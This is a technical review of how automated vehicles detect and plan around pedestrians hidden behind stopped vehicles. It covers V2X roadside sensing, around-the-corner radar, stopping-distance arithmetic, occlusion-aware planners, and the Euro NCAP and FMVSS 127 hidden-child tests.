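Those figures are again for vehicles. Position errors should lower detection scores more for pedestrians because they are smaller. If a 0.7 m square box around a pedestrian on the map shifts sideways by half a metre, its IoU with the correct box is 0.17. A car's box 1.8 m wide still has an IoU of 0.57 after the same shift, so it counts as a match. A report that places a pedestrian half a metre from their true position is still a useful warning for emergency braking, unless the error moves them out of the car's lane.

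### Trials and installed equipment

Most trials at real crossings have warned people instead of controlling self-driving cars. The Texas Department of Transportation (TxDOT, 2026) reports on a project in College Station that put radios at five intersections and on 49 university buses. When a bus is about to turn across a crosswalk or bike lane, an outline of a bus lights up above the pedestrian sign and a loudspeaker announces "Caution bus turning".

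The US Department of Transportation (USDOT) lists this and other projects in *Vehicle-to-Everything (V2X) Technology* (2026). In College Station, people's sense of safety rose by up to 88% in surveys, but this doesn't show that collisions fell. USDOT says pedestrian collision warnings helped prevent 24 crashes in Tampa, Florida. That number must be an estimate, because prevented crashes can't be observed. A California study found 99% fewer crashes between right-turning cars and pedestrians, but only in simulation.

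In the closest of these trials to self-driving, on a university campus in Indiana, connected automated vehicles stopped 62.9% more smoothly when they detected pedestrians. Smoother braking suggests the vehicles reacted earlier, but the result doesn't include a collision rate.

USDOT's *V2X Accelerator Reaches Critical Milestone* describes a $60 million programme with sites in Arizona, Texas and Utah. The Texas and Utah teams demonstrated their systems in July and August 2026, with vehicles from car manufacturers taking part. During the Texas demonstration, heavy rain made the traffic lights hard for drivers to see, but the system still detected pedestrians or other vulnerable road users. The sites had to pass these demonstrations to receive further funding. USDOT hasn't yet published the full reports, so the rate of missed pedestrians is unknown.

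Coverage is still limited. USDOT's national plan, *Saving Lives with Connectivity* (2024), aims to equip a quarter of the signal-controlled intersections in the 75 largest US metropolitan areas by 2028. METRO Magazine reports that Georgia has a ten-year funding plan for all the signal-controlled intersections on its state routes. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of a large US road corridor where connected vehicles made up about 6% of traffic. The German and Chinese datasets come from research sites at three intersections in Ingolstadt and 28 in Beijing, so they are a poor guide to how ordinary intersections in Europe and China are equipped.

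Even a complete count of intersections with roadside units would overstate how many can detect the pedestrian who crosses late. ITS America (2023), an industry association, defines a roadside unit as a radio. If the radio broadcasts only when the light will change, a car learns nothing about the person in front of the truck. The intersection also needs a camera, lidar or radar with a view of the crossing, and software that detects people. Equipment from different manufacturers must also use the same message format, according to a lesson from College Station in USDOT's *Use Standardized Cellular Vehicle-to-Everything (C-V2X) Message Protocols to Ensure Vendor Interoperability* (2025).

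### Radar echoes from walls and parked cars

Car radar has a wavelength of a few millimetres. A plastered wall is smooth at that scale, so it reflects radar much as a mirror reflects light. A signal can travel from the car to the wall, on to a hidden person, and back by the same route. The radar measures only the total distance and the direction of the returning echo, so the person seems to be behind the wall, at the position of their mirror image.

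Suppose a building's front runs parallel to the road, 4 m to the right of the car's radar, and the late crosser is 2.6 m to the left of the radar's path. The crosser is then 6.6 m from the wall, so the echo appears to come from a point 6.6 m behind it. If the car knows where the wall is, it can mirror that point across the wall to get the crosser's true position.

*Seeing Around Street Corners* (Scheiner, Kraus and colleagues, 2019; presented in 2020) was the first paper to show that reflected radar signals could detect hidden pedestrians and cyclists in real streets, using ordinary automotive radar frequencies. The signals reflected off house fronts, garages, a guard rail and rows of parked cars, and a lidar on the car located these surfaces. The software treated an echo as reflected if it appeared to come from behind a surface and the straight line from the car to that apparent position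 passed through the surface's visible part.

Because the Doppler effect, the change in frequency that a moving object causes, gives only the speed along the signal's path, Scheiner and colleagues assumed that the hidden person was moving parallel to the wall:

speed = measured speed / cos(angle between the person's path and the signal's path)

That works for a cyclist on a side street lined with houses. But the pedestrian who crosses late is running straight towards the wall, so the formula would give the wrong direction and usually the wrong speed.

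In four test scenes, the system's average precision for hidden pedestrians was 45% at an IoU of 0.5 and 68% at an IoU of 0.1, which the researchers consider enough for a collision warning. Its tracking score, which falls with every miss, false alarm and identity switch, was 0.58 for hidden road users and 0.85 for visible ones.

The geometry is less favourable for the late crosser than these results suggest. A wall 4 m to the right gives the radar the view it would have from 8 m to the right. From 20 m back, the reflected signal reaches the runner 51 cm before the truck's corner, compared with 11 cm for a direct view. The reflection therefore gains 0.13 seconds, much less than the pole does. From 7 m back, it gains 0.38 seconds, but by then a car at 30 km/h has too little room to stop.

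Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Radar-Based NLoS Pedestrian Localization for Darting-Out Scenarios Near Parked Vehicles*, used radar signals reflected off parked cars to locate hidden pedestrians. Parked cars come and go, so a stored map can't show where these reflecting surfaces are. The researchers' software instead finds the cars in a camera image, estimates their distance, corrects the estimate with radar, and then traces the signal's path between the cars. In three test scenes, it first located the hidden pedestrian 0.5 to 1.4 seconds before any part of the person appeared in the front camera.

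The researchers counted a position estimate as correct if it was within about 1.1 m of the true position, and 81% to 90% of frames met that standard. Accuracy was lower when a second pedestrian was present, partly because reflections from people in plain view created false targets. The tests took place at a purpose-built site with two parked cars, with the test car 7 m from the centre of the intersection. A car travelling at 30 km/h with a processing time of 0.4 seconds needs about 8 m to stop, even on a dry road. The method therefore looks more useful for a car moving slowly along a narrow street than for one approaching a green light.

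In *Doppler-aided Position-Velocity Tracking of Hidden Objects using mmWave Radar*, Cheon, Garg and Dave (2026) tracked a hidden target with an average error of 9 cm. But their radar stood still indoors, facing a panel of drywall, and in most tests the target was a small robot in an area about 1.5 m square. They also warn that the Doppler signal can weaken when the target slows, turns or stops, as a pedestrian in front of the truck might.

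Reflected radar echoes are weak. Yasmeen, Kundu and Ram (2026), in *Around-the-corner Radar Sensing Using Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface*, strengthened them with a panel that directs the radar beam into the hidden area, and detected the motion of people walking there. Their experiment used 5.5 GHz, far below the frequencies car radar uses, which start at 76 GHz. A city would also have to install and maintain the panels, whereas bouncing signals off existing walls needs no roadside equipment.

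### Whether a car can count on outside help

ITS America supports V2X, arguing that on-board sensors are limited to line of sight. Reflected radar and the lidar echoes from under a bus in Waymo's San Francisco example are exceptions, but they depend on a suitable wall or gap. Without one, only a sensor with another viewpoint can detect someone the car has never had in view.

Kim and colleagues object that V2X is useless where there is no infrastructure and that maintenance is expensive. Gaps in coverage appear even in V2X-Real, a dataset recorded to study sharing. In one part of it, Zhao and colleagues found no other car or roadside unit within 70 m in 27% of 717 frames, and a roadside unit in range in only 43%. In another part, only 7 of 1,253 frames had neither in range, so a researcher could make coverage look good or bad by choosing which part to use.

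How far a car can trust shared data is harder to measure. In a simulation with several connected cars, Zhao and colleagues added strong random noise to one car's features, and accuracy fell by only 0.7 points because the other cars' views compensated. Filters meant to exclude untrustworthy partners lowered accuracy by 13 to 21 points. But the test used random noise, whereas a deliberate attack could be designed to hide a person, and a crossing with a single sensor pole has no other viewpoint for checking a false message. Messages can also be wrong without any tampering. Zhang and colleagues note that roadside cameras have difficulty distinguishing people who use canes or walkers.

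The two positions are compatible if messages can only make the car more cautious. A report of someone in front of the truck is a good reason to brake, and a false report usually causes only an unnecessary stop. A missing message is not evidence that the crossing is empty, because the pole's battery may be flat or the message may be late, so the car still has to choose a speed that is safe given its own view. The harder disagreement is over whether a car should ever drive faster because a pole reports the crossing clear. If the pole missed a pedestrian, the roadside system would then help cause the collision.

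## Choosing a speed when someone may be hidden

No detector finds a fully hidden pedestrian, and few crossings have a roadside sensor that could report one. The planner therefore has to choose a speed that allows for people the car can't detect. The right speed depends on how close the car will be when a hidden person comes into view and how quickly it can then react and brake.

### When the late crosser comes into view

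Suppose the car's main sensor is on the roof, 2 m behind the front bumper, and the car is in the middle of its lane. A straight line from the sensor past the truck's front right corner marks the edge of the hidden area. This line forms two right-angled triangles with the same angles, one beside the truck and one in front of it, so their sides are in proportion:

y / g = w / L, and therefore y = g × w / L

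Here L is the distance along the road from the sensor to the truck's front, and w = 2.25 m is the sideways distance from the sensor to the truck's right side. The runner's path is g = 1 m in front of the truck. The result, y, is how far the runner still has to go to reach the truck's corner when they come into view.

When the sensor is 6 m from the runner's path, the bumper is 5 m from it and y is 38 cm. If the car is 2 m wide, the gap between it and the truck is 1.25 m. The runner then has 1.63 m to cover before reaching the car's path, which takes 0.54 seconds at 3 m/s.

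The formula also shows why a yield line set back from the crossing helps. If the truck had stopped 3 m from the runner's path, a sensor 6 m behind the truck's front would have detected the runner 1.1 m before the corner.

### Can the car stop?

A car travels on at full speed while it reacts, and then brakes. With speed v, reaction time t and deceleration a, the stopping distance is

d = vt + v² / (2a)

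With a reaction time of 0.4 s and braking at 7 m/s², typical of a dry road, a car at 30 km/h (8.33 m/s) needs 3.3 m + 5.0 m = 8.3 m. Setting d equal to the available distance D and solving for v gives the highest speed from which the car can stop in time:

v = a × (√(t² + 2D/a) − t)

If the runner appears 5 m ahead of the bumper, this speed is 6.0 m/s, or 21.7 km/h. A car at 21 km/h stops about 24 cm short of the runner's path. A car at 30 km/h has 1.7 m left when it starts braking, so it is still moving at √(8.33² − 2 × 7 × 1.67) = 6.8 m/s, or 24 km/h, when it reaches the runner's path. It arrives 0.62 seconds after the runner appeared, when the runner has just moved in front of the car, and its front left corner hits them.

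A small reduction in approach speed leads to a larger reduction in impact speed. A car that approaches at 25 km/h instead of 30 hits the runner at 15 km/h instead of 24.

The next table changes one value at a time and keeps the distance at 5 m. The wet-road figure is an assumption. The figure for snow or ice is based on Graubohm, Salem and colleagues (2023), who note in *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* that winter conditions can reduce braking to less than 1 m/s².

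| Conditions | Highest speed that stops in 5 m | Impact speed from 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction 0.4 s, braking 7 m/s² | 21.7 km/h | 24 km/h |
| Reaction 0.2 s | 25.5 km/h | 17 km/h |
| Reaction 1 s | 14.1 km/h | 30 km/h (braking has not started) |
| Wet road, braking 5 m/s² | 19.3 km/h | 26 km/h |
| Snow or ice, braking 1 m/s² | 10.0 km/h | 29 km/h |

### The gap beside the truck

A speed of 21 km/h is safe only if the runner appears at least 5 m ahead, which the planner can't predict. To be safe whenever the runner appears, the car must always be able either to stop before the runner's path or to get its front past that path before the runner arrives.

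The hardest case is the one in which the car and the runner would arrive together. If the runner needs T seconds from coming into view to reaching the car's path, the car is then vT metres away. Setting its stopping distance equal to vT gives

v = 2a × (T − t)

T depends mainly on the gap between the car and the truck. At the usual gap of 1.25 m, T is about 0.65 s and the highest safe speed is about 12.5 km/h. If the car moves half a metre to the right, away from the truck, T rises to 0.77 s and the highest safe speed to 18.5 km/h. If it instead moves half a metre closer to the truck, T falls to 0.54 s and the car has to slow to about 7 km/h.

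Moving to the right helps mostly because the runner has farther to run, which adds 0.17 seconds, while the better view adds only about 0.03 seconds. Graubohm and colleagues likewise cite earlier work that found that sideways distance was the most important protection. They also point out that no speed prevents someone from running into the side of the car, since that can happen even when the car is standing still.

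### Planning for the worst case

The simplest planning method applies this arithmetic to an imagined pedestrian. In the version by Graubohm and colleagues, the planner does the following:

1. It finds every hidden area large enough to contain a person, possibly a child.
2. It places an imagined person at the hidden point closest to the car's path.
3. It assumes that this person sets off straight towards the path at a fixed top speed, and checks whether they could get in front of the car.
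4. If they could, it limits the car to the highest speed from which it can still stop.

The researchers tested this rule in simulation with fairly moderate assumptions: a pedestrian moving at 1.6 m/s, a reaction time of 1 s and braking at 6.5 m/s². On a 50 km/h road, the car passed 1 m from a parked camper van. It had to start slowing about 20 m before the van, and the rule limited its speed to less than 1 m/s for a short distance.

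They then simulated a narrow street with a 30 km/h limit and three camper vans, which the car passed with a gap of only 32.5 cm. The drive took 16.8 seconds without the rule and 29.1 seconds with it, so each van added about 4 seconds. With extreme assumptions (black ice, very slow reactions and pedestrians who sprint), the drive took 76 seconds.

The reaction time is much of the reason the car has to drive so slowly. A pedestrian at 1.6 m/s crosses a 1 m gap in 0.63 seconds, so a car that needs one second to react can't respond in time at any ordinary speed. With a reaction time of 0.4 s, the formula for v above would allow at least 10 km/h beside the same van. Graubohm and colleagues chose 1 s because the reaction time has to cover the whole delay until the brakes act, and because a car doesn't follow a new speed limit instantly.

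*Occlusion-aware Risk Assessment and Driving Strategy for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) uses a "phantom pedestrian zone" instead of a single point. The zone is the part of a strip along the route that the sensors cannot observe. The method considers only pedestrians who break the traffic rules, because they can be anywhere a law-abiding pedestrian can be, and elsewhere.

### Keeping track of where someone could be

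A worst-case planner without memory treats a hidden area as possibly occupied even if the sensors showed a moment ago that it was empty. Methods based on reachable sets avoid this. They divide the ground into cells and mark those where a hidden person could be. At each step, they extend the marked area by the distance a person could have covered and remove the cells that the sensors now show are empty. The car must avoid any cell that a hidden person could have reached by the time the car gets there.

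For example, suppose the car has a clear view of the road to the left of the truck and detects nobody there. Half a second later, someone running from that side at 3 m/s could be at most 1.5 m along the truck's 2.5 m wide front, so the car can rule out anyone from that side having reached the right corner. After about 0.8 seconds, it can no longer rule this out.

The sets are reliable only if hidden pedestrians move no faster than the assumed top speed. *Safe, Deterministic Trajectory Planning for Unstructured and Partially Occluded Environments* (2021) describes a planner for parking garages that extends hidden areas by 1.5 m, the distance someone walking at 1 m/s covers in 1.5 seconds. The late crosser would cover 4.5 m in that time. *Overcoming the Fear of the Dark* (2023) describes a method that tracks reachable cells over time but assumes hidden objects don't move from one area of its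 map to another. This keeps the sets small, but the method can miss someone who does move between areas.

A safety filter can also use reachable sets to check another planner's commands. *OcclusionCBF* (2026) describes a filter that changes a command only when a hidden object could make it unsafe. In a test with wheeled robots at a blind crossing, a filter that ignored the hidden area reacted too late and the robot collided. With OcclusionCBF, the robot steered away from the hidden area before it detected anything. The mathematical guarantee covers only the movements in the predicted sets, so it doesn't apply to a person who moves faster than the assumed limit.

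### Planning with probabilities

A worst-case planner slows down just as much for a hidden area that is almost certainly empty as for one that probably contains someone. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, takes the difference into account. The planner keeps a belief, which is a probability for every possible situation: nobody there, someone standing 1 m behind the truck's corner, someone running, and so on. After each action and observation, it updates the belief:

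new probability of a situation ∝ probability of the observation in that situation × sum over earlier situations (probability of moving from the earlier situation to this one × earlier belief)

It then chooses the action with the best expected result, given a large penalty for a collision and small ones for driving slowly or braking.

*Pedestrian Collision Avoidance System for Scenarios with Occlusions* (Schratter, Bouton and colleagues, 2019) combined such a planner with automatic emergency braking (AEB). The planner handled the approach to hidden areas and could brake at up to 4 m/s². The AEB system braked at 10 m/s² when a collision was otherwise unavoidable. The simulations included crossing scenes from Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, with the car at 50 km/h, and scenes in which no braking was necessary.

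| System | Collisions | Emergency stops | Mean speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEB alone | 3 | 24 | 43.5 km/h |
| POMDP alone | 0 | 0 | 30.2 km/h |
| Both | 0 | 4 | 32.7 km/h |

At these average speeds, 100 m takes 8.3 seconds with AEB alone, 11.9 with the POMDP and 11.0 with both. The combined system can approach a hidden area faster than the POMDP alone because it can brake harder, which it sometimes has to do. The planner was designed for pedestrians moving at no more than 2 m/s, a limit the late crosser would exceed.

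A POMDP can also give a value to actions that improve the view. Schratter and colleagues used a simplification called QMDP, which assumes that everything becomes visible after one step. This makes the calculation much easier, but the planner then gives no value to moving for a better view. *Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception* (2021) reviews planners that include such moves. *Estimating Visibility from Alternate Perspectives for Motion Planning with Occlusions* (2024) speeds up the choice by mapping what would be visible from each position, so the planner only has to look up each candidate path.

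*Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) describes a planner with an explicit reward for finding out whether someone is there. The planner represents its belief with 100 imagined pedestrians and compares 100 candidate manoeuvres at each step, which takes about 18 milliseconds. Two additions make it more cautious. While the view is blocked, it doesn't treat the lack of a detection as evidence that nobody is there. It also makes some of the imagined pedestrians suddenly speed up, stop or turn back.

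The researchers simulated 600 encounters with a pedestrian behind an obstacle. The times in the table cover only the runs without a collision.

| Planner | Collisions | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Reacts only to visible people | 82.2% | 6.5 s |
| Always slows to a fixed speed near the obstacle | 41.3% | 7.8 s |
| Learned by trial and error | 27.5% | 4.2 s |
| Belief-based planner | 5.3% | 8.7 s |

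The planner's starting belief about whether a pedestrian was hidden had a large effect on how often it collided. When it assumed nobody was there, it collided in 75% of runs. With a starting probability of 20%, the rate was 29.3%, and with 80% it was 5.3%, while the average time rose from 6.4 to 8.7 seconds. But every simulated run contained a pedestrian, so a higher starting belief was always closer to the truth. On a real street, most stopped trucks hide nobody, and the same setting would delay the car by over two seconds at many of them for no benefit.

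### Risk fields

A risk field is a map that assigns a level of danger to every point on the road. The planner looks for a path through the low values. Wang, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *DRIFT*, calculate how the field changes with an equation similar to the one for smoke drifting in the wind:

change in risk = spreading − transport + new risk − decay

The model adds risk around visible vehicles, where lanes merge, and in the areas hidden behind trucks. It moves this risk along with the traffic and spreads it out to reflect uncertainty about positions. Risk decays slowly while a hidden area grows, so it builds up there, and decays quickly when the area comes back into view.

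DRIFT's field responded to a new hidden area in 0.31 seconds on average, compared with 0.65 seconds for RiskNet, the best of the earlier methods tested. The last improvement, from 0.62 to 0.31 seconds, came from linking decay to the view. Near-collisions were 1.4% more common with occlusion than without it under DRIFT, and 3.5% more common under RiskNet.

These results provide little evidence about the late crosser, because the hidden road users were mainly vehicles behind trucks and the tests used recorded traffic and synthetic scenes. The researchers also didn't measure how much time a car would lose by following the field, so the results can't show whether DRIFT balances caution and progress better.

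### Learned policies

A learned policy is a network that turns sensor data directly into a path or into steering and braking. It can learn by copying expert drivers or by trial and error in simulation. Hidden pedestrians are hard for both approaches because the sensor data don't show the person, so the network has to learn from indirect signs such as a stopped bus.

In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the trial-and-error policy learned to swing around the obstacle quickly, on nearly the same path every time. It had no collisions when the pedestrian rushed out, but it often failed when pedestrians behaved in other ways. The fixed slow-down rule, by contrast, collided in 86.7% of runs when the pedestrian rushed out but in only 10.8% when the pedestrian stopped in the road.

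### Collisions avoided and time lost

*Safe Driving in Occluded Environments* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) measured both sides of the trade-off for six controllers in the driving simulator CARLA. Pedestrians walked out at 1 m/s, at random times, from behind a truck parked at an intersection.

Their own method starts with a large number of simulated approaches from different distances and speeds. The share of these that end without a collision gives a table of safety probabilities. On the road, the car looks up its current value. If it is above the target, the car drives normally. Otherwise the controller makes the smallest change in acceleration that satisfies

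rate of change of safety probability ≥ −α × (safety probability − target)

With a target probability of 0.95, a current probability of 0.90 and α = 0.2, the probability has to rise by at least 0.01 per second. The car brakes gently when the probability is slightly below the target and harder when it is far below.

The table shows one of the five starting conditions, with the car 120 m away and moving at 6 m/s. The researchers ran 50 trials for each setting.

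| Controller | Trials without a collision | Travel time |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-probability method | 98% | 23.5 s |
| Brakes whenever any hidden risk exists | 98% | 31.4 s |
| Always stops at the intersection | 96% | 28.8 s |
| Reachable sets (OA-MPC) | 90% | 29.2 s |
| TransFuser, a learned policy | 70% | 19.1 s |
| Cruise control with emergency braking | 74% | 9.3 s |

The new method was as safe as braking for every hidden risk and saved 8 seconds. But the difference between 98% and 96% is a single collision, so the ranking of the safest methods is uncertain. In theory, the reachable-set method should have been the safest. Wang, Jia and colleagues attribute its collisions to an inaccurate model of how the car moves.

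The cruise-control time of 9.3 seconds is hard to explain, since a car that keeps to its starting speed of 6 m/s takes 20 seconds to cover 120 m. The experiment may also have made late reactions look worse than they are, because the emergency brake used a command of only 0.05, when full braking in CARLA is 1. However, the researchers note that small brake commands in CARLA can slow a car sharply.

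A 98% safety level would be far too low for real traffic if someone came out from behind every truck. It could be acceptable only if such encounters were very rare.

*OnCue* (2026) shows how the timing of a simulated pedestrian affects the results. In 59 tests with a hidden pedestrian, a basic planner collided in 17. It would have collided in only 3 with the pedestrian in full view, so the blocked view caused most of its collisions. A conservative version of the planner collided in none of the tests and an occlusion-aware version in 1, while PDM-Closed, another planner, collided in 20.

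In those tests, the pedestrian set off at a fixed time, so a slow car could avoid a collision by arriving after the pedestrian had gone. When the pedestrian instead set off in response to the car's position and speed, the conservative planner collided in 2 tests and PDM-Closed in 27. The second setup is a better test of whether slowing down works, because a real car can meet a pedestrian at any moment.

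### Does the car have to crawl past every parked vehicle?

The usual objection to worst-case planning is that it would bring city traffic almost to a halt. Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems, gives a well-known example in *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios*. RSS, or Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, is the company's set of formal rules for safe driving. In the example, a line of parked cars hides a child who might run out at 10 km/h. Mobileye calculates that even a car passing 5 m to the side of the parked cars would have to drive slower than 1 m/s, and calls this "too defensive".

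The example exaggerates the problem. A child running at 10 km/h takes 1.8 seconds to cover 5 m, and a car at 30 km/h can stop in 1.6 seconds. Mobileye's figure comes from a safe-distance rule that leaves out whether the child could reach the car in time. But the objection is sound when the gap is small. The simulations by Graubohm and colleagues account for timing, and the car still crawled past the camper vans.

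#### Limits on plausible behaviour

RSS addresses the objection by limiting what a car has to expect. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) sets out the original rule, which requires a car to act as if any hidden position could contain a road user moving at any possible speed, unless that would require the person to behave unreasonably. Unreasonable behaviour includes moving faster than a set limit, which depends on the place and on who has priority. For instance, the car may assume that a pedestrian won't jump out in front of it from behind a parked car.

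Once the person comes into view, the ordinary rules apply. Under an additional test from Mobileye, the car is not responsible for a collision if, after the person became visible, it did not accelerate, braked until the impact, and had a lower average speed than the pedestrian. The late crosser runs at 10.8 km/h, while the car that hits them at 24 km/h averages 29 km/h after they appear, so it fails the test.

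Graubohm and colleagues find the two parts of RSS contradictory. Under one part, very low speeds are ruled out as unnatural, while the other can require a car to drive below 10 km/h near hidden areas to avoid responsibility. They also object that RSS mainly addresses who is responsible rather than how many people get hurt. A car could follow the assumption that pedestrians won't jump out and still hit a child who does.

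The law offers some support for limits of this kind. Graubohm and colleagues explain that German drivers don't have to expect adults on the sidewalk to run into the road without warning. But this principle of trust doesn't cover children, and a planner can't tell who is behind a van. The principle also fits poorly for a late crosser who started before the light changed, because that person has done nothing unusual.

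#### How likely is someone to be there?

A car can also slow down more where hidden pedestrians are more common. Suppose it drives the last 20 m before the crossing at 12.5 km/h instead of 30, which adds 3.4 seconds. If one stopped truck in 1,000 hides a runner whom the faster car would hit, slowing down adds just under an hour of total delay for each collision avoided. If it is one truck in a million, the delay is 39 days. Most people would probably accept an hour of delay to avoid a collision, but 39 days is a much harder choice.

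Nobody seems to have good figures for how often pedestrians enter the road from hidden areas. Graubohm and colleagues say developers would need this rate to calculate the remaining risk. They think developers shouldn't decide alone which of these collisions are acceptable, and suggest that cities could instead remove the places where people can step out unseen right beside traffic.

Context can make up for some of the missing data. Koç, Yurtsever and colleagues argue in *Pedestrian Emergence Estimation and Occlusion-Aware Risk Assessment for Urban Autonomous Driving* (2021) that earlier planners made too little use of visible clues and prior knowledge to predict whether someone will come out. Mobileye's *Responsibility Sensitive Safety* gives the example of a crowded school drop-off zone, where human drivers are extra careful. Chen and colleagues propose that a model trained on images and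 language could set the initial probability of a hidden pedestrian, for instance by making it high when a bus has stopped at a crosswalk.

The best clues to the late crosser are the marked crossing, the light that has only just changed and the truck that hasn't moved. None is conclusive, but together they justify a lower speed than a truck parked mid-block would. A planner trained on thousands of empty crossings may learn to ignore these clues. The 75% collision rate with a starting belief of zero shows the danger of assuming that no one is there.

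### Needless braking

A planner that brakes too often can cause rear-end collisions and frustrate passengers and other drivers. Tests that contain only dangerous scenes can't reveal this problem, since a car that always brakes would pass them. Schratter and colleagues therefore included scenes in which a pedestrian crossed without getting in the car's way. The AEB system correctly didn't react to the pedestrian, but the POMDP planner slowed down. The planner also slowed for a hidden area with nobody in it, both with and without AEB, though it slowed less with AEB.

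*A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) scores versions of its model mainly by the share of critical moments at which the planned path avoids a pedestrian who comes out from a hidden area. But a version can be chosen only if its rate of unnecessary braking is at most 0.10. It must also reach a minimum score for remaining stopped, which rules out versions that keep their braking rate low by setting off too soon.

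A car may slow down needlessly because of perception errors as well as its planning rule. In the CARLA tests, TransFuser tended to slow down for trees and street lights, perhaps because it misidentified them as obstacles, yet it still hit pedestrians at the intersection. A lower average speed therefore does not show that a car slows down where it needs to.

Slowing down can leave a car stuck. In *Autonomous Vehicle Speed Control for Safe Navigation of Occluded Pedestrian Crosswalk* (2018), Thornton simulated a car that had to drive around a vehicle blocking its view of a crosswalk. With a planner that ignored the hidden area, the car narrowly missed the pedestrian. Another planner slowed the car according to how much of the scene was hidden, to about 2 m/s. Because this planner looked a fixed time ahead, the lower speed shortened the stretch of road it considered, and it could no longer find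 a way around the vehicle.

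## Testing the whole car with a hidden pedestrian

A car can detect a runner in the first frame and still hit them because the planner or the brakes respond too slowly. Only a test of the complete vehicle measures the combined delay. These tests are usually run on a track, where a moving platform carries a soft dummy out from behind parked cars. Test organisations developed them for automatic emergency braking in cars with human drivers, so they only partly suit self-driving cars.

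### The child behind the parked cars

Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) sets out the current European test. Two cars are parked on the near side of the road (the right side in countries that drive on the right), with the smaller one next to the child's path and the larger one behind it. The test car approaches at a steady 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 or 60 km/h, and a child dummy crosses from the near side at 5 km/h. The laboratory times the dummy so that a car that didn't brake would hit it 25%, 50% or 75% of the way across the car's front, measured from the near side. With day and night versions, this makes 36 combinations.

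The impact point determines how long the child is in view. Suppose the car is 2 m wide and passes 1 m from the parked cars. At 5 km/h (1.39 m/s), the child takes 1.08 s to get from the edge of the parked cars to the 25% point. The table combines these times with a reaction time of 0.4 s and braking at 8.8 m/s², about the most that the track's minimum friction coefficient of 0.9 allows.

| Planned impact point | Time in view | Highest speed from which the car can stop |
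|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.08 s | 43 km/h |
| 50% | 1.44 s | 66 km/h |
| 75% | 1.80 s | 89 km/h |

The protocol's "running" child moves at 5 km/h, the speed of a brisk adult walk. If the child moved at 8 km/h, the car could stop in the 50% case only if it were travelling at 32 km/h or less. Euro NCAP includes this higher speed among its "robustness layers", small changes that make it harder to tune a car to one exact scene. In other layers, the child starts closer to the road or follows a path angled by 20°. Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) has a section on different arrangements of the obstruction.

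Points depend on the speed at impact. In a test at 60 km/h, a car that avoids the child gets the full point for that combination. It gets 0.75 for an impact at up to 10 km/h, 0.5 at up to 20, 0.25 at up to 30 and nothing above that.

The manufacturer first predicts the result of each of the 36 combinations. Euro NCAP then randomly picks five daytime and five night-time runs for the laboratory to test, from those where the manufacturer expects to score. If a result is worse than predicted, the manufacturer can pay for two more runs, and the car has to match the prediction in both. Euro NCAP is more lenient when predictions come from approved simulations. If only one of three basic runs matches its prediction, the manufacturer keeps a third of the points with simulation evidence and none without it.

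The hidden-child test is worth 2.5 of the 100 points for crash avoidance. Frontal collisions account for 60 of those points, according to *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme*. A car could therefore hit the hidden child in every run and still, in principle, score 97.5. A buyer who cares about this test has to look up its individual result.

### The American rule

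The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) includes a similar scene in FMVSS No. 127, its May 2024 safety standard for new cars. The child test is narrower than Euro NCAP's but has a stricter pass mark.

| | Euro NCAP | FMVSS No. 127 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Consumer rating | Legal minimum for new cars |
| Child's speed | 5 km/h | 5 km/h |
| Car's speed | 10–60 km/h | 10–50 km/h |
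| Planned impact point | 25%, 50% or 75% | 50% |
| Light | Day and night | Day |
| Result | Points for a lower impact speed | Pass only if the car doesn't touch the dummy |

*Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) records manufacturers' requests to allow contact at up to 10 km/h and to let a car pass with, for example, five successes in seven runs. NHTSA refused both. The second request had some logic, because a car that avoids the dummy 95% of the time has a 23% chance of at least one failure in five runs. Under the five-in-seven rule, it would pass a given test more than 99% of the time. But a car that hits the child dummy in one run out of five would also pass 85% of the time, which is hard to defend as a minimum standard.

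NHTSA corrected the hidden-child test because it was stricter than intended for very narrow cars. It was probably stricter because the middle of a narrow car is closer to the parked vehicles, so the child reaches it sooner. NHTSA also turned down a petition from Autotalks to include V2X, which could have warned a car about a child its own sensors couldn't detect.

As of early December 2026, cars must comply by 1 September 2029, with an extra year for small manufacturers. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* announced a proposal to move these dates to 2031 and 2032. Although its title says "Extends", the change is not final and is open for public comment. The industry has also challenged the rule in court. Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026) explain in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* that the case had been on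 hold since February 2025.

China's rating programme, C-NCAP, added pedestrian scenes with a blocked view in its 2024 rules.

### How cars perform

A Euro NCAP score combines results from many speeds into one number, and most of those results are the manufacturer's predictions. The score therefore doesn't show how often a car hits the hidden child at each speed.

The best-known collision rate comes from 2019, when the American Automobile Association (AAA) tested four cars with a child dummy that darted out from between two parked cars. At 20 mph (32 km/h), the test cars hit the dummy in 89% of runs. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) has improved a good deal since then, so this rate doesn't apply to new cars.

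Most of the more recent American evidence is about other scenes. None of the cars in NHTSA's 2020 research met all the requirements that later went into FMVSS No. 127. NHTSA says one car in its later tests did, and cost less than the average new car. The manufacturers' association objected that even this car didn't avoid contact in every run of the hardest test with a vehicle ahead. In tests by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the share of vehicles that always stopped for a stationary car from 70 km/h rose from 10% to 56% between the 2023 and 2024 model years. This is fast progress, but a stationary car is in view for the whole approach, so the result is weak evidence of how these vehicles would respond to a child who appears a second before impact.

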